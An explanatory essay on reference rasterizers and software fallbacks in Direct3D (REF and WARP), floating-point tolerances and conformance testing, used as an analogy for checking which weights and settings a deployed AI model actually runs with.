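# Reference Rasterizers and Software Fallbacks as a Model for Checking AI Systems

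## What are reference rasterizers, software fallbacks and reference implementations?

A reference rasterizer is a program that draws three-dimensional graphics entirely in software. It is slow, but its authors make it as correct as they can so that people who build faster graphics hardware can compare their hardware with it. The best-known example is REF, the reference rasterizer for Direct3D, which is the part of Microsoft Windows that games and many other programs use to draw in three dimensions. Microsoft later wrote a second, much faster software implementation called the Windows Advanced Rasterization Platform, or WARP. Developers also use WARP for comparison, but it is a software fallback too, because it takes over the drawing on computers that have no working graphics hardware.

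The same arrangement could be useful for AI. Most people who use a large AI model see only its answers, while a company runs it on machines and software of its own choosing. With a trusted implementation of the same model, an outsider could compare those answers with its output, much as developers compared a graphics card's pictures with REF's. This is only an analogy, since the phrase "trusted reference implementation" in AI papers does not appear to come from Direct3D. But graphics engineers have used the arrangement for decades and know its difficulties.

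### From triangles to pixels

A graphics program describes a scene as triangles, often a great many of them. Each triangle has three corners, called vertices, and each vertex carries a position and some other data, such as a colour. Rasterization is the step that works out which pixels on the screen a triangle covers. One standard method goes edge by edge. For an edge running from point A to point B, and a pixel whose centre is P, compute

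E = (Bx − Ax)(Py − Ay) − (By − Ay)(Px − Ax)

The sign of E shows which side of the edge the pixel's centre is on. If all three edges give the same sign, the centre is inside the triangle. Take a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The pixel centre (1.5, 1.5) gives 6, 4 and 6, so the triangle covers that pixel. The centre (2.5, 2.5) gives 10, −4 and 10, so the triangle does not cover it. The centre (2.5, 1.5) gives 6, 0 and 10, so it is exactly on the sloping edge. If a neighbouring triangle shares that edge, there has to be a rule for which triangle gets the pixel, or the picture may have a hole there or a pixel painted twice. Direct3D has such a rule, because without one two chips could draw different pictures without either being wrong.

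Rasterization is one stage in a longer pipeline. The Microsoft engineer Blythe (2006) describes the whole pipeline in *The Direct3D 10 System*. Before rasterization, small programs called shaders move the vertices to their places in the view. The rasterizer then turns each shape into fragments, which are candidate pixels. Another shader computes a colour for each fragment, and a final stage compares depths so that near objects hide far ones.

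A game controls the graphics card by calling functions in Direct3D, which hands the commands to a driver. The driver is software specific to the card, and it turns the commands into ones for that particular chip. As Blythe explains, a developer writes shaders in a high-level language, and Microsoft's compiler turns them into an intermediate code that isn't native to any real chip. The driver then compiles that code into the chip's own instructions while the game is running. Every family of graphics chips therefore comes with its own compiler, and the same game passes through quite different driver code on computers with different chips.

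Driver bugs are one reason why chips drew different pictures. Another is that the rules had gaps. *D3D #8*, an entry in a developers' FAQ from the Direct3D 9 years, explains that the written rules left some points "undefined" and only recommended a behaviour on others, and each chip maker was allowed to fill the gaps in its own way. Features also varied. Developers whom Microsoft surveyed while designing Direct3D 10 complained about differences in feature sets, resource limits, arithmetic precision and storage formats. Blythe reports that they worked around these differences by writing separate versions of the drawing code for a few families of chips, plus a lowest-common-denominator version for everything else.

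Direct3D 10 made nearly every feature mandatory and specified the arithmetic and drawing rules far more strictly than earlier versions, though it still allowed some numerical leeway. According to Blythe, the first priority was consistent behaviour across chips, and the second was better accuracy, as hardware costs allowed. An error that varies with the customer's graphics card is much worse than a small error that is the same on every machine, because developers can design around the consistent one.

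### Specification, reference, test and oracle

Engineers use four terms for the pieces of this arrangement, and people often blur them.

The *specification* states in writing what an implementation must do. For Direct3D 10, it covers rules such as how to round numbers, how to filter a texture (an image that the hardware stretches over a surface) and which pixels a triangle covers. A *reference implementation*, such as REF, is a working implementation that people trust to follow the specification and use to check others. In principle, the reference is wrong wherever it disagrees with the specification. In practice, developers often learn the rules by running the software, and Blythe warns that when the rules don't define how to handle an error, programs can come to rely on whatever an implementation happens to do.

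A *conformance test* is a fixed test that an implementation must pass to count as following the specification. Microsoft's Windows Hardware Quality Labs ran a set of these for graphics devices. Passing them shows that a device gave acceptable results on the tested inputs, but not that it will do so on every input a game might produce.

In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is right. It can be a formula, a stored picture of the expected result, a second program, or a person looking at the screen. Somebody can work out the answer in advance for a test that draws one triangle, but not for a frame of a commercial game, which even at 800 by 600 has 480,000 pixels, each the result of several shaders and a lot of arithmetic. The main reason to build a reference implementation is that it produces an answer for any input, including inputs that no test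 author thought of. That answer is useful only to the extent that people trust the implementation.

### REF

REF emulates a generic graphics card on the computer's CPU. Microsoft's *direct3d_ref accelerator in C++ AMP*, a post from one of its developer-tools teams, describes REF as single-threaded, extremely accurate and very slow. Single-threaded means that it does one thing at a time, whereas a graphics chip does thousands at once. REF also supports every Direct3D feature, which the graphics cards of the time often did not.

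The Microsoft post suggests thinking of the reference rasterizer as 1,000 times slower than typical hardware, which would make one second of play take almost 17 minutes. *D3D #8* reports that it rarely got above three or four frames a second on a powerful PC. Both speeds are too slow for playing games, but the figures are inconsistent for a demanding game, since no card was drawing one at 3,000 frames a second. The thousandfold figure is therefore best read as an order of magnitude for some workloads.

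Microsoft supplied REF only with its developer kit and told developers not to use it in finished products. It would have been too slow to serve as a fallback on customers' machines anyway. In VirtualDub's *Taking a look at D3D10.1's WARP driver*, an independent programmer adds that developers had no right to redistribute REF and that it would not start on a machine without a display.

What developers got in exchange was a very clean comparison. To switch a Direct3D 9 program from the graphics card to REF, a developer changes one parameter in the call that creates the device. Microsoft's documentation promises that code written for the hardware device will run on the reference device without modification. The program and its inputs stay the same and only the layer underneath changes, so any difference in the picture has to come from that layer, or from the way the program depends on it. (A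 game that reacts to the clock or to a player's hands will not give the same inputs twice, which is presumably part of why *D3D #8* advises developers to build in a way of playing back recorded input. The other part is that nobody wants to play for an hour at three frames a second to reach the scene with the bug.)

Driver developers also used reference software. Microsoft's *Direct3D Mobile Reference Driver (Windows CE 5.0)* (2006) describes a reference driver for handheld devices. Developers could compare its output with that of their own drivers while debugging. According to the same page, the reference driver is useless for judging how fast a program will run.

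The software reference for Direct3D 10 came out before any hardware did. According to Blythe, the project started in early 2003, the team shared its first software prototypes in late 2004, and a public software reference followed in late 2005, with the first chips due in 2006. In the meantime, outside developers used the reference to move several large Direct3D 9 programs to Direct3D 10, which revealed "rough edges" in the design while there was still time to fix some of them. The team also used the reference pipeline, together with a simulated driver, to measure the overhead of Direct3D's own code. Issuing one drawing command took 154 processor cycles, compared with 1,470 under Direct3D 9. Blythe adds that the final answer would have to wait for real hardware and drivers.

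The team had also written sample programs, for effects such as soft shadows and motion blur, to try out the new features. Blythe writes that these samples later served to validate the hardware. The samples supplied the inputs for checking the new chips, and the reference provided a trusted way to compute the correct outputs. A checker needs both, because a reference reveals very few errors without well-chosen inputs.

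### Which part is at fault?

Developers routinely used REF to find the cause of a strange picture. They ran the same program on the graphics card and on REF, then compared the results.

| Picture on the hardware | Picture on REF | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No fault shows up on this input. Other inputs may still go wrong. |
| Wrong | Right | The driver has a bug, or the program assumes that the card supports something it does not. |
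| Wrong | Wrong | The program has a bug. More rarely, the driver's authors and REF's authors misread the specification in the same way. |
| Right | Wrong | The program depends on behaviour that the specification leaves undefined, or on a quirk of that one chip. Or REF has a bug. |

Microsoft's *Device Types*, a page of the Direct3D 9 documentation, covers only the two middle rows. It assumes that REF is correct, so if the picture is wrong on both devices, the program must be at fault. That assumption is reasonable, because a developer's new and barely tested code is far more likely to be wrong than a reference that thousands of people have used. But the two devices could share a misreading of the specification. Running them again will never expose it, because they will still agree, so somebody has to go back to the specification.

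The last row tends to surprise people, and *D3D #8* explains how it can happen. Where the specification gives no rule, REF still has to draw something, and in most such cases its picture closely matches the picture from one of the real cards. A program that looks fine on its developer's own computer may have been written around a different choice. REF's picture is then no more correct than the card's, because the specification doesn't define a correct one. The developer learns that the program relies on behavior that varies from one machine to another.

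Even the second row needs further checking, because it has two possible explanations. The Microsoft post on REF gives the usual next step, which is to try the newest certified driver for the card. If the fault goes away, it was in the old driver. *D3D #8* suggests looking up how the two pieces of hardware differ, since many such faults occur when a program tries to use a feature that one of the cards lacks.

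Running the program once on the card and once on REF shows whether the two pictures match, but the developer, who knows what the scene should look like, has to judge whether either is right. Suppose an artist wanted a blue sky and a programmer typed in the number for green. The card and REF will both draw a green sky, so the pictures will match even though both are wrong, and the driver did not cause the mistake.

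### WARP

WARP was released with Direct3D 11 and Windows 7. According to Microsoft's WARP guide, WARP grew out of REF's codebase and connects to Direct3D through the same interface as REF. A developer could therefore rename the WARP file to REF's file name and put it in the program's folder, and the program would render with WARP when it requested REF.

WARP's speed comes mostly from compiling at run time. A simple emulator decodes and executes each shader instruction again for every pixel. WARP does the decoding once, using two compilers. The first takes the shader and the current drawing settings and produces a stream of commands that each act on several values at a time. The second turns those commands into machine instructions suited to the computer's processor. WARP also batches drawing commands until there are enough to keep the processor busy, and spreads the work over all the available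 cores.

VirtualDub's author examined the machine code that WARP generated to draw one flat rectangle. The code processed pixels in two-by-two blocks and did a full division for perspective at every pixel, although a flat image needs no such division and a faster approximation exists for images that do. The author guessed that WARP's designers wanted it to be general and accurate, and that an approximation might not have been good enough. If so, the designers kept some of REF's priorities as well as its code.

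Microsoft published frame rates for the game *Crysis*, run at 800 by 600 with every quality setting at its lowest. WARP averaged 7.36 frames a second on an eight-core 3.0 GHz processor, while an NVIDIA GeForce 8800 GTS card averaged 84.80, more than eleven times as many. Intel's integrated graphics, a cheap chip built into many computers, averaged only 5.17, so WARP on a high-end processor was faster than some low-end graphics hardware. Doubling the cores from two to four on the same type of processor raised WARP's average from 3.48 to 5.69, which is less than double. These numbers date from around the release of Windows 7 in 2009, and Microsoft now labels them as probably neither accurate nor relevant, but they still give a rough idea of WARP's speed. It was far faster than REF but far slower than a decent graphics card, and 7 frames a second is not really playable.

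VirtualDub similarly found that WARP was fast for software but still dropped frames when drawing a single full-screen rectangle on a good desktop processor of the time. According to VirtualDub, the benefit was that developers could use 3D drawing without worrying about the rare computer that had no 3D hardware.

That is the first of WARP's two jobs. Microsoft says WARP is used when the computer has no graphics card, the driver is missing or broken, the card has hung or run out of memory, or the program runs on a server. Since Windows 8, WARP has sat behind a built-in "basic" display adapter, so the switch is automatic. Software rendering is good enough for windows and charts, but mostly not for games. Walbourn's *Anatomy of Direct3D 12 Create Device* gives developers sample code that skips the software adapter when choosing a device and allows it only in development builds. The released game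 would then show an error message or use an older version of Direct3D on the customer's hardware, instead of running too slowly in software.

WARP's second job, which used to be REF's, is to help developers trace faults. A developer who sees something odd can switch to WARP to find out whether the program or the driver is causing it. Microsoft also cites automated testing on servers without a graphics card as a use, since WARP is fast enough to run tests that would have taken REF all night. Microsoft checks WARP itself by comparing its output with that of hardware on a large library of single frames captured from real applications. Most of the pairs look almost identical, and Microsoft says the small differences it finds are within what the Direct3D 10 specification allows.

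WARP replaced REF gradually. For the app-store programs introduced with Windows 8, REF rendered images correctly but could not display them, so Microsoft's documentation recommended WARP for confirming driver bugs. Direct3D 12 completed the change by dropping the reference driver setting from its function for creating a device, and programs that use software rendering now have to select the WARP adapter explicitly. In the forum thread *D3D12 Reference/Software/WARP device?*, one participant explains that REF and the original WARP both depended on a mechanism for plugging in a complete software driver, and that Microsoft had since abandoned that mechanism.

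Under Direct3D 12, then, WARP is both the implementation that developers check against and the emergency fallback, which saves Microsoft a lot of work. The two jobs conflict somewhat, because a fallback has to be fast, and the clever code generation that makes it fast is prone to subtle errors. WARP may also have inherited errors from REF's code. By October 2022, it had known faults in its shader compiler, texture sampler and rasterizer. Microsoft's *Announcing WARP preview with Shader Model 6.7 support* (2022) said these had limited WARP's "utility as a truly reliable test tool" for recent graphics work. The version then in Windows was also several revisions behind on shader features. The team rewrote much of the compiler and began to publish WARP as a separate download, so that developers would not have to wait for a new version of Windows.

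Since then WARP has caught up. The August 2024 version was the first stable release to report support for Direct3D feature level 12_2, which Microsoft markets as DirectX 12 Ultimate and which includes ray tracing. Version 1.0.18, released on 24 February 2026, added support for shader model 6.9, a new revision of the shader language. Two days later, Microsoft's *Announcing Shader Model 6.9 Retail and New D3D12 Improvements* (2026) made that revision official. Developers whose graphics cards lacked the new features could try them immediately with WARP. Version 1.0.20 followed on 28 May 2026.

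The release notes that Microsoft publishes with these downloads show that a reference can be wrong. The notes for version 1.0.20 begin with "numerous" correctness fixes to the generated code, on every type of processor that WARP supports. A fix from April 2025 concerns shaders that multiply two numbers and subtract a third, for which WARP had sometimes used the instruction that adds the third number. Another change that month concerns shader operations that let one pixel's calculation read a value from its neighbour's. Microsoft changed WARP to return zero when the neighbour is inactive, "to better match real hardware behavior", so in this case the hardware served as the reference for the software.

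### The same layers in an AI system

A language model stored on a disk is mostly a very long list of numbers called *weights*. The rest is a fairly short set of instructions for the arithmetic that combines the weights with an input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until somebody changes them. Some developers publish their weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and others keep them secret.

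The model does not work on letters or words. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are common words or pieces of words, each with a number. The model takes the tokens so far and computes one score for every token that could come next, typically tens of thousands of scores or more. These scores are the *logits*. A standard formula turns them into probabilities: token i, with logit zᵢ, gets

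pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and T is a setting called the temperature. With only three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives 87, 12 and 2, so the favourite wins more often.

*Sampling* is the step that picks one token at random according to those probabilities. A random number generator makes the choices, starting from a number called the sampling seed, and the same seed always gives the same series of random numbers. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, and each round depends on every earlier choice, so one different token early on can completely change the rest of the answer. In graphics, a wrong pixel usually doesn't affect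 its neighbours.

Running a large model is expensive, and a common way to cut the cost is *quantization*, which means storing the weights, or doing the arithmetic, with fewer bits per number. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on far cheaper hardware. Because the numbers are rounded, the quantized model computes slightly different logits from the original. How much worse its answers are depends on the model, the method and the task.

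The *serving software* sits between the user and the weights, roughly where the Direct3D runtime and the driver sit between a game and the chip. It receives requests from many users, groups them to keep the hardware busy, splits the arithmetic over several chips (usually descendants of the graphics chips that REF imitated), and does the sampling. It may also put hidden instructions before the user's text. Like a driver, it can have bugs, and these leave the weights unchanged.

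The *deployed system* that users reach consists of the weights, the serving software, the settings and any hidden instructions. The *provider* is the organisation that runs this system and sells or gives access to it. The provider may be the company that trained the model, or another company that downloaded published weights and rents out access to them. In either case, the customer sends text and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The customer has to take the provider's word for which weights produced the text, at what numerical precision they ran, and what text came before the question.

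## How close must a graphics device come to the reference?

Two graphics cards can both pass Microsoft's tests and still draw slightly different pictures, because chips have to round nearly every number they calculate and don't all round the same way. Making every chip match REF bit for bit would have required too much extra hardware, so the Direct3D specification limits how far a result may be from the right answer. The limits are strict for some parts of the drawing process, vague for others, and absent for a few.

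### Measuring rounding errors

Graphics chips do most of their arithmetic with 32-bit floating-point numbers. This format can hold only about four billion different values, so a chip usually has to round the exact result of a calculation to a nearby value. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, from about 0.00000012 just above 1 to 8 near 100,000,000. Engineers call this gap a *unit in the last place*, or ULP. Stating a limit in ULPs lets one rule cover both large and small numbers.

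Ordinary processors mostly follow a standard called IEEE 754, which requires them to return the value nearest to the exact answer, so the error is at most 0.5 ULP. According to NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754*, the standard guarantees that basic operations, such as addition and square root, give the same results on every implementation.

Direct3D 10 was looser. Blythe gives its limits as 1 ULP for addition, subtraction and multiplication, and 2 ULP for division and square roots. (Microsoft's *Floating-point rules (Direct3D 10)* gives a stricter limit for division, 1 ULP.) Under these limits a chip could truncate, dropping the digits that don't fit instead of rounding to the nearest value. Truncation can cause an error of almost 1 ULP. For example, the exact sum of −100,000,000 and 1 is −99,999,999. Rounding to the nearest available value gives −100,000,000, while truncating gives −99,999,992,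 which is seven-eighths of a ULP from the exact sum.

Direct3D 10.1 tightened the limit to 0.5 ULP for addition, subtraction and multiplication, and set 1 ULP for reciprocals, according to Microsoft's *Direct3D 10.1 Features*. Under a 1 ULP limit, a chip can usually return either of the two values on either side of the exact answer, so two correct chips can disagree. Under a 0.5 ULP limit, only the nearer value qualifies, except in an exact tie, and truncation no longer passes. The tighter limit made chips more accurate and also made them agree with each other, which had been the designers' first priority.

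Some of the smaller rules follow the same order of priorities. Blythe explains that a shader gets 0 if it reads past the end of an array. Any other number would be just as correct, but every chip returns 0.

### Several operations in one step

Shaders constantly multiply two numbers and add a third. They also compute dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair and add up the results. Chips often do such a calculation with a single instruction, called a fused operation. According to *VK_KHR_shader_fma*, a document from Khronos, the industry group behind the Vulkan graphics interface, a fused multiply-add is more accurate than two separate instructions because the chip doesn't round in between, and it commonly takes less computation. Vulkan's original multiply-add function did not have to be fused, so programs that needed the extra accuracy could not rely on it.

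Microsoft requires a fused operation in Direct3D to be no less accurate than the same operation done in separate steps. For this comparison, chip makers allow each step its usual 1 ULP of error and use whichever order of steps gives the worst result.

Adding numbers in the worst order can give a very inaccurate sum. For example, the exact sum of 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1 is 2. But the available values near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 and rounding to the nearest value gives 100,000,000 again.

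| Order of adding | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000,000, then 1, then 1, then −100,000,000 | 100,000,000; 100,000,000; 100,000,000; 0 | 0 |
| 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000, then 1 | 100,000,000; 100,000,000; 0; 1 | 1 |
| 100,000,000, then −100,000,000, then 1, then 1 | 100,000,000; 0; 1; 2 | 2 |

Each addition in the table is off by at most an eighth of a ULP, but the final answer, 0, is more than eight million ULPs from the correct answer, 2, because ULPs are much smaller near 2 than near 100,000,000. Truncation can produce a larger error. On a chip that truncates, starting from −100,000,000 and adding 1 twice gives −99,999,992 and then −99,999,984, and adding 100,000,000 gives 16.

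When a dot product adds these four numbers, Microsoft's rule permits all of these answers. The tolerance for a fused operation therefore depends on its inputs. The rule lets chip designers add the products in whatever order suits the circuit. Microsoft tightened its requirements in Direct3D 10.1, but this changed little for fused operations. Direct3D 11 still allows an error of 1 ULP for each step of a fused operation, while a separate addition must be within 0.5 ULP.

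Compilers can cause the same trouble by rearranging a program's arithmetic. A developer gives this as one reason why vendors' results differ in *Would ANGLE CL numerical accuracy (OpenCL on SPIR-V) match native driver accuracy?* (2026), a mailing-list thread. Another is that some chips perform operations marked as low-precision with 16 bits, and others with 20 or 32. (Language models add up far longer lists of numbers, so the order matters there too.)

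### Exact, bounded and loose rules

The rule for which pixels a triangle covers is exact, even for a pixel whose centre is on an edge. Microsoft's *Rasterization Rules* assigns such a pixel to the triangle that has that edge as a top or left edge. A top edge is horizontal and above the other two edges, and a left edge is any non-horizontal edge on the triangle's left side.

This settles the case left open earlier, where the pixel centre (2.5, 1.5) lies on the sloping edge of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Vertical coordinates on a screen increase downwards, so the sloping edge is on the triangle's right, and the pixel does not belong to that triangle. It belongs to the neighbouring triangle with corners at (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4), which has the same edge on its left.

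Direct3D used to be less strict. An old page of its documentation, *Triangle Rasterization Rules*, states the top-left rule but warns that it may not apply to all hardware. Microsoft's *Point, Line, and Triangle Filling Requirements* named two of REF's source files as examples of the rules for driver writers.

Two chips that follow the same exact rule may still cover different pixels, because they may start from slightly different triangles. A shader calculates the corners' positions, and its arithmetic is only accurate to within a tolerance. The chip then rounds each position to a grid with 256 steps per pixel, as described in Microsoft's (2015) specification for a newer drawing mode. For a corner 500 pixels from the edge of the screen, one ULP is about 0.00003 of a pixel and a grid step is about 0.004, so the rounding usually removes any disagreement. Occasionally, a corner lies almost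 exactly halfway between two grid points, and the two chips round it in different directions. A pixel along the edge may then belong to the triangle on only one chip.

The arithmetic rules allow any answer within a set range, which doesn't have to extend equally in both directions. For example, in that newer mode, conservative rasterization, a triangle covers every pixel it touches, however slightly. Apart from some triangles that collapse into a line, a chip must never miss such a pixel, but it may include extra ones up to half a pixel away, or 1/256 of a pixel on higher-tier hardware. The chip needs this margin because it rounds the positions of the triangle's corners but must still include every pixel that the unrounded triangle would have touched.

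The highest tier also reports whether a pixel lies entirely inside the triangle. The tolerance is reversed here, so the chip may fail to report a pixel that is only just inside, but it must never report one that is not entirely inside.

Antialiasing makes a slanted line look less jagged by partly colouring the pixels along its sides. The rules for antialiased lines are loose, and Microsoft states that there is no single "best" way to draw them. It offers one method as a guideline, chosen by experiment because the lines looked smooth and even, and asks only for "reasonable" tolerances in tests against it. A program cannot query which method a chip uses, so a developer who needs to know has to draw some lines and measure them.

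### Cases with no rule

Where the specification leaves a choice open, other devices don't have to make the same choice as REF. In multisampling, for example, the chip tests several points within each pixel instead of just the centre. At the edge of a triangle, a shader can use a colour from the covered part of the pixel, and the Direct3D 10 rules allow that colour to come from anywhere in that part. According to Microsoft, REF normally uses the centre if the triangle covers it, and otherwise the first covered point it finds moving outwards. If another device uses a different point, its picture can differ slightly in colour from REF's along every edge without there being a bug.

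Microsoft has sometimes closed such gaps later. By Direct3D 11, the shader model defined the position as the first covered point, and a certification test uses that definition. In other cases the designers forbade the program instead. Some shader instructions measure how fast a value changes from one pixel to the next, and their result is ill-defined inside a branch that only some of the pixels take. Blythe reports that the compiler rejects shaders that use these instructions there, so no developer can come to depend on one chip's result.

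Many gaps remain, and for some of them Microsoft recommends WARP as a way to get a "more deterministic or debuggable result".

### The Windows certification tests

Microsoft's certification tests for graphics hardware depend on how strict the rule being tested is. For the exact coverage rules, Microsoft's *WGF11 Fill Rules* describes a test that draws triangles and points in many positions relative to the locations where the chip samples each pixel. The test repeats this for different image formats and numbers of samples, and checks each time that the device follows the rules.

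The specification does not tightly define how a chip calculates colours that change gradually across a triangle. The test in Microsoft's *WGF11 Rasterizer* therefore checks only that neighbouring pixels differ and that the values follow the gradient along an edge, so a chip could pass even if every colour were somewhat wrong.

The same test is much stricter about some functions added in Direct3D 11, one of which lets a shader get a value at any of 256 grid positions within a pixel. The test calculates the correct values in advance, so it needs no picture from REF. The device's result must lie between the values expected at the neighbouring positions, both left and right and above and below, which gives a tolerance of one grid step in each direction.

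Other tests compare whole pictures. The test in Microsoft's *WLP RGB Rasterization* draws a scene using the basic features that Windows requires, such as shading, transparency and texture filtering. It does this once on the graphics card and once on REF, then compares the pixels, "allowing the standard 15% difference". Microsoft does not explain what the 15% refers to. If it is the share of pixels that may be wrong, 72,000 pixels of an 800-by-600 picture could be wrong. If it is how far each pixel's brightness may be off, every pixel could be off by about 38 levels out of 255. Either way, a device that passes draws roughly the right scene but could still have faults that a player would notice.

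WARP also passes the standard hardware tests. Microsoft ran it on Direct3D 10 applications, benchmarks, and sample programs from NVIDIA and AMD, then compared how WARP and hardware rendered the captured frames. A captured frame holds the drawing commands for one picture, so both devices start from the same input. The comparison shows where the two pictures differ, but someone must still determine whether the difference is allowed, because most of the specification's numerical limits apply to single operations rather than frames. Microsoft says the differences are within tolerance, but that conclusion depends on a further check it does not describe.

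### Intervals of acceptable answers

The test suites for Vulkan and WebGPU, an interface that lets web pages use the graphics chip, handle tolerance more systematically. For each operation and input, they compute the lowest and highest answers the specification allows, and a device passes if its answer falls within that range. Testers using REF must choose the tolerance themselves, because REF supplies only a single answer.

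The repository that holds the Vulkan suite also has tests for OpenGL ES, an older interface used on phones. The Android Open Source Project's *Precision tests for built-in functions* (2014) describes how they work. The test calls a function with mostly random inputs, reads back the result and compares it with the interval. The limit is just under 1 ULP for addition and 2.5 ULP for division. For the exponential function it is 3 + 2|x| ULP, which grows with the size of the input. For the sine of an angle between −π and π, a high-precision result may be off by up to 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The test also rejects impossible answers, such as a sine above 1, even within the error limit.

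WebGPU uses a similar idea, which WebGPU CTS's *Floating Point Primer* credits to the Vulkan suite. It distinguishes five kinds of accuracy:

- *Exact* results have no tolerance at all. This applies to comparisons, for example, which can only be true or false.
- *Correctly rounded* results can usually be either of the two values around the true answer, because WebGPU does not fix the direction of rounding.
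- An *absolute* limit is a fixed distance from the true answer.
- A *ULP* limit grows with the size of the answer.
- An *inherited* limit comes from a formula made of other operations.

Inherited limits are the hardest to calculate. The tangent of an angle, for instance, inherits its accuracy from dividing the sine by the cosine. At π/4 (45 degrees) both are about 0.7071, and a device may return anything from 0.7066 to 0.7076 for each. The lowest acceptable tangent is the lowest sine divided by the highest cosine, and the highest is the reverse:

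0.7066 / 0.7076 ≈ 0.9986  and  0.7076 / 0.7066 ≈ 1.0014

The true answer is 1. The division adds 2.5 ULP, too little to affect these figures. A device could therefore be more than 11,000 ULPs away from the true tangent and still pass. Near π/2 (90 degrees), every finite answer passes under WebGPU's rules. The cosine there is close to 0, so its interval includes 0, and dividing by a number that might be 0 can give a result of any size.

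The same happens when an intermediate result is too large for the format. Suppose a program takes the largest possible number, adds it to itself and then subtracts it again. The right answer fits in the format, but the first sum does not, so a device may return any value. WebGPU CTS states that such a test only confirms that the calculation finishes. The suite assumes a "slightly adversarial implementation" that uses all the freedom the rules allow. This avoids failing devices that follow the specification, but it also lets some poor ones pass.

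The accuracy of the intervals depends on the arithmetic used to compute them. The WebGPU suite calculates true answers with 64-bit numbers, which are usually, but not always, precise enough to check 32-bit results. It leaves some cases at the very edge of the 32-bit range untested because of the extra work. Where the OpenGL ES specification gives no precision, the Android tests use a limit meant to be reasonable, so in practice the test writers help set the rules. The tests set no such limit for inverting matrices larger than 2 by 2, because there are several possible methods.

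According to *WebGPU Conformance Test Suite*, WebGPU's conformance tests are normative, which means that an implementation must pass them to conform, and any mismatch between the tests and the specification is a bug. The suite's guide for contributors describes the suite as arguably more important than the specification, because the suite forces implementations to agree.

### From one operation to a whole picture

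Limiting the error in each operation gives the picture some protection. Suppose that a shader multiplies 100 numbers to get a brightness between 0 and 1, and that every multiplication errs by a full ULP in the same direction. The final error is about 0.000012. A typical screen shows 256 levels of brightness for each colour, about 0.004 apart, so the error would change the displayed level for only about one pixel in 300, and by a single level, which nobody would see.

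This reasoning fails when large numbers cancel, as in the sum above, and also when a program makes a yes-or-no decision. Game developers often draw a leaf as a flat rectangle and have the shader discard every pixel with an opacity below 0.5. A chip that calculates exactly 0.5 keeps the pixel and draws green, while one that calculates 0.49999997, the next value down, discards it and the blue sky shows through. Both chips followed every rule, so the limits on single operations don't limit how different two pixels can be.

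Arithmetic tests do not show that a driver combines the operations correctly. A driver could pass them all and still leave out a triangle, so test authors need to check pictures too. The Android Open Source Project's *Rasterization Tests* (2014) shows how to do this when the rules are incomplete. The tests compare a device's points, lines and triangles with those from a software rasterizer, and allow their positions to be off by one pixel. OpenGL ES does not specify which triangle should fill a pixel on a shared edge, so the reference tries all the valid combinations. The tests also draw neighbouring triangles with colours that add together. A pixel painted twice comes out too bright and a missed one stays dark, so the test can check that each pixel was filled exactly once without knowing which triangle should have filled it.

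Some programs need a device to give the same result for the same calculation more than they need it to match the reference closely. A game may draw a scene once to find the nearest surface at each pixel, and then again to colour only the surfaces at exactly those depths. If the second pass calculates a depth that differs by one ULP, the surface can disappear in patches, even though both depths are within tolerance. Blythe writes that separate shaders must be able to get the same result from the same calculation. The Direct3D 10 designers therefore defined several levels of optimization that limit how the driver's compiler can rearrange arithmetic.

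Vulkan has a similar division. Khronos' *Invariance* states that the specification is "not pixel exact" and does not guarantee matching images from different implementations. But if a program repeats the same commands from the same starting state on one device, the result must be identical, except where shaders write to shared memory in no fixed order. Khronos calls this a weak requirement, because a device could satisfy it and still change every pixel in the scene when one small polygon moves. Vulkan therefore also requires that certain changes have no side effects. For example, restricting drawing to one part of the screen must not alter the pixels inside that part.

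## What can serve as the reference for an AI model?

Microsoft wrote both the rules for Direct3D and the software that developers used as a reference for checking graphics cards. No organisation does both jobs for AI, so anyone who wants to check a model first has to decide what to compare it with. Possible references range from a short program that adds two lists of numbers to a complete online service. The smaller ones are easier to trust, because a person can read the whole program, but they cover less of what reaches the user.

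### Single operations

A language model's arithmetic consists of a few dozen kinds of operation, such as adding two *tensors* (grids of numbers) or multiplying them as matrices. Developers write models in a framework such as PyTorch, and a compiler translates the operations into instructions for a particular chip, much as a graphics driver does with shaders. This works only if everyone agrees on exactly what each operation does.

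ONNX is a common format for describing models from different frameworks. Its developers supply a Python interpreter to clarify what the operations mean and to help people debug conversion tools. They don't intend it for production, and speed is not a goal. According to ONNX's source code, the interpreter may not match the written specification everywhere, and the specification takes precedence where they differ.

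OpenXLA, an AI compiler project, has a set of operations called StableHLO. OpenXLA's developers put readability before speed in their StableHLO interpreter, so that people can read the code when the written definition of a complicated operation is hard to follow. The code for addition in OpenXLA's *Interpreter Design* is a simple loop that takes one number from each tensor, adds the two and stores the sum, which is much easier to check by eye than code written for a fast chip.

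OpenXLA's documentation lists 91 of StableHLO's 96 operations as working in the interpreter. Of the other five, two generate random numbers and two convert numbers to and from a quantized form. Without these four, it is harder to check a language model's sampling and quantization, which depend on them.

The chip designer Arm publishes a reference model and a conformance suite for a third set of operations, TOSA. To test a chip, an engineer takes a small network, sometimes just one operation, and some input tensors. The reference model checks that the network is valid, computes the output and writes it to a file. The chip then runs the same network on the same inputs, and a checking program compares the two outputs.

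The engineer also needs to know how large a difference to allow. For some operations, a fixed number of ULPs won't do. Chips often raise a number to a power by way of its logarithm:

xʸ = exp(y × ln x)

Suppose the chip's value for ln 2 is off by one ULP and everything else is exact. Then 2² is off by about one ULP, but 2²⁰ is off by about ten, because the chip multiplies the error in the logarithm by 20. In July 2025, Arm's engineers revised the test for powers to account for the errors allowed in logarithms and exponentials. They also added a mode in which the reference model supplies the permitted error along with the answer, which REF did not do.

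The tests also need maintenance. That same month, Arm's engineers changed the check for dot products so that it could not suppress a NaN, the value a chip returns when a calculation has no valid numerical answer.

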